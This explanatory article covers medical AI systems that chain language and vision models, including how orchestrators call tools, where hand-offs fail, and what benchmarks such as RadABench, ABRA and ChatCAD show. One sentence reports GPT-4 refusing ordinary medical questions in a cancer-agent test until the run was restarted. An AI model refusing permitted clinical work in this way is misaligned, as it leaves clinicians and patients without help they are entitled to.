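# Medical AI systems that chain language and vision models: how they work, where they fail and who checks them

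## What these systems are and why medicine uses them

Some medical AI systems chain several models together. One model reads an X-ray or a tissue slide, another searches the patient's record, and a language model plans the work, collects the results and drafts a text for a clinician. Most earlier medical AI did a single job, such as grading eye disease from a photograph of the retina. The newer systems include such single-purpose models as components and use a language model to direct them.

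In the 1970s, a program called MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics by working through hand-written rules, but it proved brittle because people had to write and maintain every rule. Deep learning later produced models that matched specialists on narrow visual tasks. The first wave of medical systems that use a language model to direct other software came in 2024. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, trace this history and provisionally count 557 studies of medical agents between January 2022 and July 2026. They also found that researchers use the word "agent" for very different things, from a program that makes one call to a database to a group of models that confer over a case, so the term needs a clear definition.

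### The parts

A large language model (LLM) is trained to continue text, and in these systems it plans, reasons and writes. A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input and answers in text. A specialised vision model does one image task and usually doesn't output sentences. For example, a classifier returns a score for each finding on a fixed list, and a segmentation model returns a mask, which is a map of the pixels that belong to a lung, a heart or a tumour.

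A tool is any model, database or program that returns a result when an agent calls it. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) sorts tools by purpose. Some fetch knowledge, such as a follow-up guideline. Some do work that language models do badly, such as measuring a lesion or calculating a dose. Others take actions in the hospital, such as flagging an urgent case or booking an appointment. Mistakes by this last group directly affect the hospital's work, whereas a badly chosen guideline only reaches a draft that somebody may still correct.

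An agent is an LLM or VLM that chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. This loop separates it from a chatbot. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes any system that only answers a medical question once, however good the answer. A product's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an agent. CheXagent, as Fan and colleagues point out, is a VLM that reads chest X-rays, so a larger system might use it as a component. MedRAX also handles chest X-rays, but it chooses tools and combines their results.

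The orchestrator is the model or program that selects which tool or agent acts next and combines the results. It is often an LLM, but it can also be an ordinary script with a fixed list of steps. A hand-off occurs when one component passes a result, file or instruction to the next. The term is useful because a case can go wrong at this point even when both components work properly.

### Two designs, often mixed

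In a tool-using system, one orchestrator calls several tools and interprets their output itself, a pattern Visual ChatGPT had already demonstrated outside medicine. One clear example is MedRAX, which, according to Xu and colleagues, plans its steps and calls classifiers, segmentation models and models that locate a named finding in the image. Fan and colleagues describe a 2025 cancer agent with a wider range of tools. GPT-4 directs it, and the tools include vision models that detect genetic features of a tumour from tissue slides, a segmentation model for scans, a knowledge base on cancer mutations and a web search. Its developers tested it on 20 realistic but simulated patients. It chose suitable tools in most instances and made markedly more accurate decisions than GPT-4 alone. These results are encouraging, but 20 cases are too few to reveal much about rare errors.

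An agent team is a system, modelled on the hospital's multidisciplinary meeting, in which several agents with assigned roles exchange views on one case. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Precision oncology*, describe a typical team in which a diagnostic agent interprets images and structured data, a retrieval agent looks up current evidence, a treatment-planning agent proposes a regimen and a monitoring agent follows the disease over time. Their proposed design adds a critic that checks the reasoning and an agent that represents the patient's preferences.

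A segmentation model returns a mask without a diagnosis, but agents in a team can return conflicting conclusions, so the system needs a way to resolve them.

Many systems mix the designs, and Fan and colleagues call their own categories "rarely mutually exclusive". In pathology, for example, a digitised tissue slide can run to billions of pixels, and no model processes all of it at once in full detail. According to Xu and colleagues, systems such as PathChat+ and CPathAgent have a supervising agent that inspects a low-resolution overview, forms hypotheses and sends other agents to zoom in on selected regions. These agents work as a team, but the supervisor directs the others much as an orchestrator directs its tools.

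Builders also have to decide how much freedom to give the system over the order of its steps. *MARC v1* (Shetty, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) presents MARC, an open-source framework that gives almost none. By default, one agent extracts evidence from a text, the next reasons over that evidence and the last returns the answer, always in that order. At the other extreme, an agent decides what to do next after every result. Bluethgen and colleagues advise builders to start with a single call to a language model, move to a fixed workflow when the steps are known in advance, and use a free-running agent only when the flexibility justifies the extra cost and risk. They think fixed workflows suit many radiology tasks. Fan and colleagues add that the more freely a system chooses its steps, the more those steps need to be evaluated along with the final answer.

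### Why designers build them

The most common reason given for using these systems is that clinical information is scattered. A decision about one patient may depend on scans, pathology, blood results, years of notes and recently changed guidelines. Xu and colleagues present agents as a way to bring these sources together over time, and Guo and colleagues argue that text-only models fall short wherever imaging and pathology must be analysed together. Time pressure makes the problem worse. British tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on cancer treatment, often spend less than two minutes on a patient, according to Cancer Research UK figures in MPost's *Oxford Pilots TrustedMDT* (2026).

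Another reason to chain models is that good specialised ones already exist. Research groups have spent a decade building models that outline organs and tumours, so it makes little sense to have a language model imitate them. Guo and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used an LLM to extract the key features for a standard ovarian cancer risk score from the radiology report, then left the scoring to a fixed algorithm. Accuracy improved. This may be more a reason to keep arithmetic away from language models than evidence for agents, but it does support the general idea of giving each step to the component that does it best.

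Shetty and colleagues argue for chaining models on engineering grounds. In MARC, users can swap the model behind one agent by editing a configuration file, so a hospital could use a cheap model for a simple step, or run the whole system on its own computers when patient data must not leave the building. The software also logs what each agent produces. If the final answer is wrong, a developer can check whether the extraction missed something or the reasoning was faulty. With a single model, the developer would have only one opaque response to examine.

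So far, these arguments rest more on the logic of the design than on data. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that their paper describes a framework and some uses for it, and isn't a comprehensive benchmark. They also write that information passes between their agents without anything being invented or lost, but that claim needs measuring. A new classifier that is easy to swap in may be better than the old one and still score findings on a different scale. Only a test of the whole chain would show whether the next component can handle the difference. Someone also has to read the logs for them to be useful.

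### An invented case

A 68-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after three days of worsening breathlessness. She has a new chest X-ray, and an older one is on file. The hospital uses a chained system with an LLM as orchestrator, a classifier, a segmentation model, a record-retrieval agent and a report writer, which is a second LLM. The patient, the system and all the numbers are made up. The hand-offs run in this order:

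1. The image archive sends the orchestrator the new X-ray, with the patient's number, the date and the doctor's question.
2. The orchestrator sends the new X-ray to the classifier, which returns a score of 0.81 for fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) and 0.34 for pneumonia.
3. The orchestrator sends the same X-ray to the segmentation model and names the region to outline. The model returns a mask, and a small program turns the mask into a measurement of the fluid.
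4. The orchestrator asks the record-retrieval agent for the relevant history and any earlier chest X-ray.
5. The record-retrieval agent returns a short summary (known heart failure, and a drug against fluid build-up that she stopped taking three weeks ago) together with an X-ray from fourteen months earlier.
6. The orchestrator sends the older X-ray to the classifier and the segmentation model, which return a second set of scores and a second mask. The small program measures that mask too.
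7. The orchestrator passes the scores, the measurements and the history to the report writer, as text.
8. The report writer sends a draft to the clinician, who checks it, corrects it and signs it, with whatever legal responsibility the signature carries.

Only the classifier and the segmentation model process the pixels. In this version, the orchestrator handles text and file references, and the report writer receives only words and numbers, so a shadow that both vision models miss cannot appear in the draft. The same two models also process two X-rays of the same woman. To keep the results apart, the system needs provenance, a record of which image, patient and component each statement came from. If the old and new measurements are swapped, the draft will describe growing fluid as shrinking and read just as smoothly.

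Following Bluethgen and colleagues' advice, a hospital might well run this case as a fixed workflow, because the steps hardly vary from one breathless patient to the next. In an agent team, a radiology agent, a heart specialist agent and a critic might instead each write an opinion and then respond to the others.

### How far the systems had got by late 2026

Most of these systems had not moved beyond laboratory research. Fan and colleagues grade evidence on five levels, from fixed test sets through simulated environments, retrospective patient data and external evaluation to prospective tests in a working hospital. They find that most evidence still comes from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert assessments. None of the image-reading systems in their table of representative work, including MedRAX, MMedAgent and PathFinder, has a prospective hospital test as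 its main evaluation. Xu and colleagues likewise judge that clinical adoption lags behind adoption in many other fields, which they attribute to the high stakes, regulation and sensitive data.

The most visible attempts to go further have involved tumour boards. *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (ASCO AI in Oncology, August 2026) covered research on an agent for blood cancers whose recommendations agreed with a board's. Agreement is a reasonable first test, but it can't show that patients would do better, and an agent that reproduces a board's decisions will also reproduce its mistakes.

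Oxford University Hospitals came closer to clinical use with TrustedMDT, which the University of Oxford developed with Microsoft. The system runs inside Microsoft Teams. MPost describes three agents, one each to summarise the record, stage the cancer and propose treatment, and each has sub-agents with their own data and tools. The hospital received approval for a two-phase pilot. The first phase compares the system's output with expert decisions on anonymised cases, and the second uses simulated meetings. Neither phase uses the system to help decide current patients' treatment. No results from either phase had come to light by late 2026.

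Systems that talk to patients by telephone are much further along. Hippocratic AI, a Californian company, sells voice agents built on a design called Polaris, in which one model holds the conversation while specialist models check it for safety. More than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians tested an early version by playing patients, according to Fan and colleagues. In April 2026 the company announced a patient-call product with "31 coordinated LLM models" and said that deployment had begun with partners including the US health system WellSpan and Cincinnati Children's (Hippocratic AI, 2026). WellSpan then extended its use of the company's agents across inpatient and outpatient care (Pennic, 2026, *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership*). In August Hippocratic AI introduced teams of voice agents under a supervising orchestrator and claimed more than 250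 million patient interactions (Hippocratic AI, 2026). It released a new version of the underlying models in November (Pennic, 2026, *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition*).

This is the best evidence that hospitals will use many models joined together, but the safety figures come from the seller. In its April announcement, the company reported that 99.90% of clinical advice was correct and that the rate of severe harm was 0.00%. Because that rate is rounded to two decimal places, it could still include almost 9,000 severe events if it covers all of the 180 million interactions the company claimed at the time. These systems handle conversation, so their record is little evidence of whether a chain can carry a finding from an X-ray into a report.

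Other phone agents are evidence of demand, but not that chains work. Atrium Health's "Anna" called 15,000 patients with high blood pressure over a couple of weeks, and more than 600 of them later received further nursing care, but the system was still being tested when WSOC-TV's *How AI is improving care, reducing burnout in Charlotte’s healthcare systems* described it. Duke Cancer Institute decided in December 2026 to extend a voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that a pilot had cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, which measures workload but not whether the callers got the right help.

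Some hospitals already use tools similar to single parts of the invented chain. Duke Health's Scout works roughly like the record-retrieval agent. It reads a patient's whole electronic record, writes a summary in one to three minutes and links every claim to its source in the chart. Duke opened it to all its trained and credentialed physicians and advanced practice providers in early July 2026, after a test with about 100 physicians. Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health’s answer to EHR information overload* quotes the health system's chief digital officer on a randomised trial in which clinicians finished tasks about 40% faster, though the trial was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed. For imaging, WSOC-TV mentions a tool at Atrium that moves X-rays with a possible finding up the reading queue.

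No named hospital is publicly known to routinely run a chain like the one in the invented case, from the X-ray through several models to a signed report. Some hospitals may do so without announcing it.

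## How the orchestrator chooses and calls its tools

In the invented case, the orchestrator starts by sending the new X-ray to the classifier. An LLM can only produce text, so the orchestrator does this by writing a short instruction, known as a tool call. The call names the tool and supplies the details it needs, known as arguments, such as a file name or the organ to outline. Ordinary software then reads the call and runs the tool. The orchestrator can name the wrong tool, supply the wrong arguments or leave out a call that the case needed.

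### Visual ChatGPT

The design was developed outside medicine, in a general system for everyday pictures. In March 2023, a team at Microsoft Research Asia connected ChatGPT, which then handled only text, to 22 vision models. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Visual ChatGPT* that training a new model on both text and images would have taken a great deal of data and computing power, while existing vision models could already describe a picture, trace its edges or generate a new one. In one demonstration, a user asks the system to turn a photo of a yellow flower into a cartoon of a red one.

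The language model receives only the image's file name, not the image itself. When a user uploads a picture, the software saves it under a random unique name and inserts a made-up exchange into the conversation, in which the user gives the file name and the model confirms receipt. If the user asks what the picture shows, the model has to send the name to a vision model and use the text that comes back.

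A component called the Prompt Manager makes this possible by converting everything visual into text. It also gives the language model a description of every tool, with its name, when to use it, the format of its inputs and outputs and sometimes an example. For instance, the description of the tool that removes objects from photos specifies that its inputs are the image path and the object to remove, separated by a comma.

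To make the cartoon flower, the language model first calls a depth estimator, which returns an image file showing how far away each part of the scene is. The language model passes that file to a model that generates a red flower with the same depth, then passes the result to another model that redraws it as a cartoon. Then it stops calling tools and answers the user.

Wu and colleagues write each step as a formula. In round *i* of the conversation, after *j* tool results, the next output is

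$$A_i^{(j+1)} = \mathrm{ChatGPT}\big(M(P),\; M(F),\; M(H_{<i}),\; M(Q_i),\; M(R_i^{(<j)}),\; M(F(A_i^{(j)}))\big)$$

Here *P* is a set of standing rules, *F* is the collection of vision models, *H* is the conversation before this round, *Q* is the user's current request and *R* is the reasoning so far in this round. The last term is the result of the tool that has just run. *M* is the Prompt Manager, which turns each of these into text, with the vision models represented by tool descriptions. The software combines these texts into one long prompt, and ChatGPT continues it with either another tool call or the final answer.

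The model has no record of the case beyond that text, and the software cuts the conversation history at 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a user mentioned early in a long conversation which of two pictures was older, that remark could be cut, and the model would continue without it.

File names make up for some of this. Whenever a tool produces a new image, the software names the file with a new identifier, the operation, the identifier of the input image and the name of the original upload. For example, "ui3c_edge-of_o0ec_nji9dcgf.png" is image ui3c, an edge drawing made from image o0ec, which goes back to the upload nji9dcgf. The name is a simple record of provenance, but it covers only the last operation and the original, so somebody has to look up each earlier file in turn to reconstruct a longer chain.

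Wu and colleagues also knew that a language model may invent file names or describe pictures that no tool has examined. Their standing rules tell the model to stay faithful to the tools' output and never make up a file name. Each request also includes a reminder that the model "must use tools to observe images rather than imagination", followed by a question, phrased as the model's own thought, about whether it needs a tool. These are only instructions, and if the model describes a picture without using a tool, the software treats the description as the final answer.

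Wu and colleagues removed parts of the tool descriptions one at a time to find out which mattered. Without a tool's name, the model guessed names until it found one that existed or ran into an error. Without the usage note, it treated a change of style as a request to replace an object. Without the input format, it supplied the wrong arguments. Removing the example did little harm in the case they show. They illustrate each failure with a single conversation and give no error rates, so the test doesn't show how often these failures occur.

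### How medical systems adapted the design

MedRAX, the chest X-ray agent, uses a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The language model writes a thought about what it needs next, calls a tool and receives the result, called an observation (Fallahpour, Ma et al., 2025). The software stores all of this in memory and repeats the loop until the model has enough information to answer, needs more from the user or reaches a time limit.

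In one worked example, a user asks MedRAX to locate the main disease in an X-ray. MedRAX first determines that it needs a diagnosis, so it calls the classifier, which returns 95% for effusion and 86% for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). MedRAX selects effusion and calls a model that locates named findings, with "pleural effusion" as the argument. That model returns the coordinates of a box. When the user asks for an outline of the most affected lung, MedRAX uses the box to identify it as the right lung and calls the segmentation model with "right lung" as the argument.

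Even in this short chain, the language model, rather than a tool, chose between two findings that the classifier had scored highly. It picked the one with the higher score, although a classifier's scores aren't necessarily comparable across diseases. It's also easy to confuse left and right, because a chest X-ray normally shows the patient's right lung on the left of the picture.

The standard version of MedRAX uses GPT-4o as its orchestrator, which, unlike Visual ChatGPT's, can process the X-ray itself as well as the tools' results. It may therefore detect results that look wrong. However, this also makes it harder to trace the source of a statement in the answer, which may come from a tool, GPT-4o's own interpretation of the image, or both.

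Fallahpour and colleagues built a test of 2,500 multiple-choice questions from published cases. MedRAX answered 63.1% correctly, and GPT-4o alone answered 56.4%. This test can't settle whether chaining beats a single model in general. It also scores only the final answer, not the tool calls. MedRAX could call an unsuitable tool and still pick the right option, or call every tool properly and answer incorrectly because one of them misread the X-ray.

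*A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes TissueLab, which mainly analyses tissue slides and scans. Its language model plans the work, writes code and calls functions, while specialised models process the images. One reason for this division is that digitised slides, and many of the results the tools produce, are far too large for the language model's input. TissueLab therefore saves every result in a shared file on the local computer, with a descriptive name such as "3Dmask" and details such as the pixel spacing. The language model inspects the names and structure, then writes code to fetch the data.

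TissueLab also uses an ordinary sorting program, rather than the language model, for part of the ordering. The system only needs to know which pairs of steps depend on each other, for example that segmentation comes before classification. The program counts how many unfinished steps each task is waiting for, runs every task whose count is zero, removes those tasks from the list and lowers the count of the tasks that depended on them, repeating until the list is empty. Tasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. This is sensible because the model can't accidentally classify cells before another tool has outlined them. But if the plan lacks a step and no listed dependency calls for it, the program won't add it.

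Li and colleagues tested the system on measuring how deeply a bowel tumour had grown into the tissue. TissueLab's plan was to outline the tumour and the surface layer of the bowel and then compute

$$\text{depth} = s \cdot \max_{p \in T}\; \min_{q \in E}\; \lVert p - q \rVert$$

where *T* is the edge of the tumour, *E* is the surface layer and *s* is the physical size of a pixel. For each point on the tumour's edge, the code finds the nearest point on the surface, and the largest of these distances is the depth. The formula also shows how little it takes for an argument to spoil a result. If the code uses the wrong value for *s*, the depth is wrong by the same factor, yet the outlines on the screen look perfect.

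On 105 tumour samples, TissueLab's measurements had a correlation of 0.84 with pathologists' measurements, and its average error was about 2 millimetres. The best competing system had a correlation of 0.38. The comparison somewhat favours TissueLab because it worked on the full slides while some of the other systems received only reduced versions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that TissueLab completed 100% of these tasks, but they counted a task as complete if the system gave a concrete, relevant answer, even if it was wrong.

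### Counting the cancer agent's calls

Neither of these tests separates good tool calls from bad ones. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) tested a cancer agent on 20 simulated patients. Their test is a better source because they listed in advance which tools each case required.

Besides the slide-reading models, mutation database and web search mentioned earlier, this agent has MedSAM for outlining tumours on scans, a calculator and a version of GPT-4 that writes radiology reports from images. Its orchestrator, GPT-4, receives a short description of each tool and its required inputs, much as in Visual ChatGPT. File names matter here too, because they contain the dates that GPT-4 uses to put the scans in order.

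For one patient, GPT-4 called MedSAM on two scans from different dates, passed the two tumour areas to the calculator and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. For another, it called the slide models, which confirmed a suspected mutation in the BRAF gene, and then searched the database for treatments for that mutation. In both cases it used the result of one call as input to the next. After the tool calls, the agent searches a collection of about 6,800 medical documents and writes its answer with citations.

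The 20 cases required 64 tool calls. GPT-4 made 56 of them, all successfully, which gives the published tool-use accuracy of 87.5%. It never made the other eight. It also made two unnecessary calls without the data they needed, and both failed.

Ferber and colleagues gave the same cases to two open models of the time, with a slightly shorter prompt. Converted from percentages into counts, the results for the 64 required calls were:

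| Model | Succeeded | Made but failed | Never made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 | 27 | 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 32 | 27 |

Llama-3 often picked the right tool but supplied invalid arguments, which made the program crash. It also made 62 unnecessary calls that failed, including calculations on meaningless numbers and requests to outline tumours at locations it had invented. Mixtral did not call the tools much of the time. These models date from 2024 and newer ones are much better at calling tools, so the counts are most useful for showing how calls go wrong. They also show that skipping a step and supplying invalid arguments are separate weaknesses. GPT-4 caused no crashes but skipped eight steps, which a developer who counted only crashes would miss.

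Ferber and colleagues report in their abstract that the agent reached correct conclusions in 91.0% of cases, but in their results this figure is the share of individual statements judged correct. They split the agent's answers into 245 statements, of which four clinicians judged 223 correct, 16 wrong and 6 potentially harmful. The six potentially harmful statements could all concern one patient or six different ones, so anywhere from 5% to 30% of the patients may have received such advice.

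The comparison with GPT-4 alone uses yet another measure. The clinicians listed a total of 109 things that good answers for the 20 patients should contain, such as a particular combination of drugs. GPT-4 alone mentioned 30.3% of them, and the full agent mentioned 87.2%. Some of this gap was inevitable because GPT-4 alone worked from text and lacked facts that the tools could supply from the scans and slides. It also lacked the document search, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the search.

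All of these figures come from a small test. With 56 successes in 64 calls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 94%, and even that is too narrow if missed calls cluster in a few difficult patients. The agent handled each case only once. When GPT-4 refused to answer a medical question, the researchers restarted the run until it answered, although in a hospital a refusal would also be a failure. A radiologist had already picked one or two suitable slices from each scan, so the agent never had to search a whole scan for the right image. Ferber and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, which seems right.

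### Longer chains and bigger toolboxes

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?*, designed a much larger test of planning. Their benchmark, RadABench, originally had no real images. Its main part is a set of 2,200 patient records, which GPT-4 wrote and clinicians checked, with 24,200 questions about them. The tools are simulations that return suitable results when an agent calls them properly. An agent's failures therefore come from how it chose, ordered or filled in its calls, not from a poor vision model. The scores are an upper limit because real tools also make mistakes.

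Even so, the models did badly on long tasks. In the current version, which covers models from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.1% of the regular tasks, 50.9% of the medium ones and 32.7% of the hardest. The other four models did worse at every level, except that DeepSeek-R1 completed 52.7% of the medium tasks. All five models' scores fell by at least half between the regular and the hardest tasks. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact scores are probably out of date.

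Success rates decline as tasks get longer because each added step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 85% of the time and one error ruins the task, it completes about 61% of three-step tasks but only 38% of six-step tasks. Real steps aren't independent, and agents sometimes recover from errors, but an agent that gets most individual calls right can still be unreliable over a whole chain.

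Zheng and colleagues argue that carrying out the plan is a bigger problem than making it. They tested this by adding unnecessary tools to the toolbox, from a handful of extras up to a total of 169. As the toolbox grew, Claude's accuracy in matching the right tools fell from 0.82 to 0.62, and the rate at which it finished executing its plans fell from 0.86 to 0.43. Plans that looked plausible at the start failed because the agent passed the next tool an intermediate result that was wrong or that the tool couldn't use. The evidence supports their ranking, but tool matching also fell by about a quarter, so choosing among many similar tools was a problem too.

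When the researchers removed a tool that the task required, agents were better at recognising that they couldn't finish than at identifying the missing tool. A hospital might meet this problem if its segmentation model covers CT but not MRI. A report of failure would be inconvenient, but an agent that misidentifies the missing tool may call an unsuitable substitute.

A newer part of the benchmark has 165 real cases and working tools. In a related test, agents had to get software to build a missing tool and then use it. Zheng and colleagues sorted 100 failures from this test by cause. In 48, the agent recognised that it needed a tool but set the tool's parameters wrongly, and in only 9 did it fail to recognise the need. Inadequate tools or outside software caused the rest. Building a new tool requires more settings than calling a finished one, so these proportions may not apply to a system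 like the one in the invented case. They do fit the pattern in the simulated tests, though, where agents found it easier to work out roughly what to do than to specify it exactly.

### Calls that work and still give the wrong answer

A call with a missing argument usually produces an error message, but if a call has the right format and the wrong content, the tool runs normally. Suppose the orchestrator in the invented case sends the classifier the X-ray from fourteen months ago and labels the result as today's. The classifier returns valid scores, and the software keeps running.

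*ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how common well-formed but useless tool calls can be. It tests ten models in a real radiology viewer with real chest CT and breast MRI scans. The agents have 21 tools for jobs such as scrolling through slices, adjusting the contrast, drawing an outline at given pixel coordinates and filling in a report. At the start of each of the 655 tasks, an agent receives the instruction and the state of the viewer but no images. It has to request every image, so looking in the right place is part of the task.

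The benchmark scores planning, execution and outcome separately. The planning score compares the tools the agent used with a reference list, ignoring order because radiologists can reasonably work in different orders. The execution score measures how well the agent carried out its calls, and the outcome score measures whether the final product was right. On tasks where the agent had to find and outline an abnormality on a CT scan, every model scored at least 89% for execution. Outcome scores were much lower, with none above 25% and the lowest at 0%, because the agents operated the viewer competently but drew the outline in the wrong place.

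Maksudov and colleagues then gave the agents the same targets, with a simulated detector supplying the finding. Outcome scores rose to between 69% and 100%. They conclude that perception is the bottleneck and that, for now, a specialised vision model should find the abnormality while the language model runs the workflow around it. This result is good evidence for the division of labour in TissueLab and the invented case, and a reason for caution about MedRAX-style systems in which the orchestrator may rely on its own reading of the image.

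This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found that execution was the weak point, but differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. In *ABRA*, an agent is given only the tools relevant to its current task, so it never has to find the right one among 169. The version with the detector also removes the tools for viewing pixels, which makes the task even simpler. Current models can handle the short, suitable list of tools in *ABRA* but struggle in RadABench, where the list is long and each call depends on several earlier ones. A hospital can therefore give its orchestrator only the tools that a given type of case needs.

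A combined score can hide the difference between using tools correctly and getting the right result. *ABRA*'s overall score weights planning at 20%, execution at 30% and outcome at 50%, so an agent that chooses and calls every tool correctly but marks healthy tissue would earn half the points. Maksudov and colleagues publish the three scores separately, and anyone comparing products should ask for the outcome score on its own.

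### Getting stuck

An agent that keeps choosing its next step may also never finish. In an early example, Visual ChatGPT repeatedly guessed at a missing tool name. After a failed call, the model's input is almost the same as before, with an error message added, so it may well produce a similar call again. Agents can also keep collecting information after they have enough.

Designers deal with this by limiting the agent's time or turns. MedRAX returns a timeout response after a maximum time. *ABRA* caps the number of turns, and an agent that reaches the cap without submitting anything scores zero for outcome, however sensible its earlier work was. Fallahpour and colleagues repeated a question up to three times if MedRAX timed out or gave an unclear answer, and marked it wrong if the problem persisted. Their 63.1% score therefore doesn't distinguish a stuck agent from a mistaken one. The difference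 matters a lot to a clinician, because a timeout at least makes it obvious that the system has failed, although the lost minutes could be serious in an emergency department.

A fixed workflow avoids most endless loops and many skipped steps, because the program sets the order of steps. For agents that need more freedom, Zheng and colleagues tried several changes to the instructions. Worked examples of complete workflows helped, and so did splitting the job among a planner, an executor and a summariser. Asking the model to check its own inputs before each call gave less consistent results.

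Zheng and colleagues also recommend having software check the parameters and do a trial run before the real call. This should catch calls with a missing file or an impossible value. To catch the orchestrator sending last year's X-ray instead of today's, the software would also need a record of each file's patient and date, and of which files the current step requires.

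## How image findings are turned into words and numbers

If the orchestrator handles only text, a program or another model must convert the classifier's scores and the segmentation model's mask into text before the orchestrator can use them. Any detail lost in this conversion is unavailable to the orchestrator unless another component supplies it.

### ChatCAD's three formats

The clearest published example is *ChatCAD* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, February 2023), which ran a chest X-ray through several vision models, converted the results into text and asked an LLM to combine them into a report. The tests used two vision models. R2GenCMN drafts a report from the image, and a classifier scores five findings: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid in the lung tissue (oedema), air spaces filled with fluid or other material (consolidation), atelectasis and pleural effusion. The LLM then revises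 the draft to take account of the classifier's results.

The classifier's scores run from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues wrote them in three formats:

1. Raw scores, with a note that a higher score means a higher possibility of illness.
2. Four verbal grades: "no sign" below 0.2, "small possibility" from 0.2, "likely" from 0.5 and "definitely" from 0.9.
3. Only the names of findings that score above 0.5, or "No Finding" if there are none.

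When given raw scores, the LLM usually copied them all into the report, which radiologists rarely do. Wang and colleagues therefore tried formats that relied more on words, and used the third format in their main test.

Suppose the hospital in the invented case installs this classifier, and it scores the new X-ray at 0.88 for effusion, 0.51 for atelectasis and 0.49 for consolidation. Depending on the format, the report writer would receive:

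| Finding | Raw score | Verbal grade | Only above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.88 | Likely | Named |
| Atelectasis | 0.51 | Likely | Named |
| Consolidation | 0.49 | Small possibility | Left out |

The verbal grades give effusion and atelectasis the same word, although the classifier scored effusion much higher. They give atelectasis and consolidation different words, although their scores differ by only 0.02, which is probably too little to mean anything. The last format omits consolidation, so the report writer can't tell whether it scored 0.49 or 0.01. This matters for a breathless patient because consolidation can be a sign of pneumonia, which is treated differently from heart failure.

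One of the sample X-rays in *ChatCAD* had scores this close to a cut-off, at 0.509 for consolidation and 0.496 for oedema. When ChatGPT received only the findings above 0.5, it reported consolidation as a diagnosis. It also reported mild oedema, presumably because R2GenCMN's draft had mentioned it. When it received the verbal grades, it called oedema a small possibility in one sentence and stated it as a fact in the next. The invented system has no separate draft, so a finding below the cut-off would be missing.

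Raw scores avoid the cut-offs, but the LLM can still misinterpret them. A classifier's score reflects how likely a finding is, not how severe it is. In another sample, the draft mentioned mild oedema and the classifier scored it 0.492, slightly less than even odds. ChatGPT treated this uncertain score as a sign of worse disease, writing that the oedema might be "more pronounced" than the draft suggested.

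A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* for ChatCAD's journal version made a good argument for keeping the numbers: radiologists might well include such scores if they had them, and doing so would make a report easier to trace. A program could pass on the score, the word and the cut-off together, even if the final report uses only words. Wang and colleagues compared the formats only by examining sample reports, so their work doesn't show which format leads to the most accurate diagnoses.

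### More findings, more false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested ChatCAD on 300 chest X-rays, 50 selected for each of the five findings and 50 with no finding. They measured recall, the share of real findings that the reports mentioned, and precision, the share of reported findings that were real. R2GenCMN alone had an average recall of 0.382 and precision of 0.616. Adding the classifier and GPT-3 raised recall to 0.781 but lowered precision to 0.504. For atelectasis, recall reached 0.991, but precision was only 0.408.

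The effect is easier to see in patients. Converted from the published precision and recall, the results for every 100 patients who really have a finding are roughly:

| Finding | Missed by R2GenCMN | Missed by ChatCAD | False alarms from R2GenCMN | False alarms from ChatCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 50 | 1 | 64 | 144 |
| Consolidation | 88 | 20 | 6 | 179 |
| Pleural effusion | 50 | 8 | 11 | 53 |

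ChatCAD caught 68 more patients with consolidation but also raised 173 more false alarms. Missing a consolidation can delay treatment for pneumonia, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics or another scan. In the invented case, a false alarm might also distract the doctor from the heart failure drug that the patient stopped taking. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if a radiologist carefully checks every finding, but they are a serious problem if a busy clinician signs the draft after a quick look. Ordinary practice would probably produce even more false alarms per real finding, because the test sample deliberately included many patients with each finding.

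The fixed cut-off may explain part of the problem. In all four sample X-rays with printed scores, the classifier scored atelectasis between 0.67 and 0.81. If it scores atelectasis that high in most patients, a cut-off of 0.5 will flag almost everyone. A hospital could avoid this by using its own patients' data to set a separate cut-off for each finding. It could also check the classifier's calibration, which is whether a finding that scores 0.7 is present in about 70% of such images. Without calibration, "likely effusion" and "likely atelectasis" may mean quite different probabilities.

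ChatCAD also had an advantage in the comparison. A reviewer noted in the *Peer Review File* that its classifier was trained on X-rays labelled with specific findings, while the competing report generators were trained only on the text of reports. The reviewer also warned that the program used to extract findings from the reports for scoring makes mistakes and was trained on reports written by humans, not LLMs. The main comparison doesn't include the classifier on its own, so it's hard to tell how much the LLM contributed.

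Once the LLM was reasonably capable, a better one made little difference. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with GPT-4, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 0.591 to 0.613. This suggests that the classifier's scores and their conversion into text limited the result more than the LLM did.

### Identifying the type of image

ChatCAD handled only chest X-rays. *ChatCAD+* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to panoramic dental X-rays and knee MRI scans, each with its own vision model. The system therefore has to identify the type of image before choosing a model.

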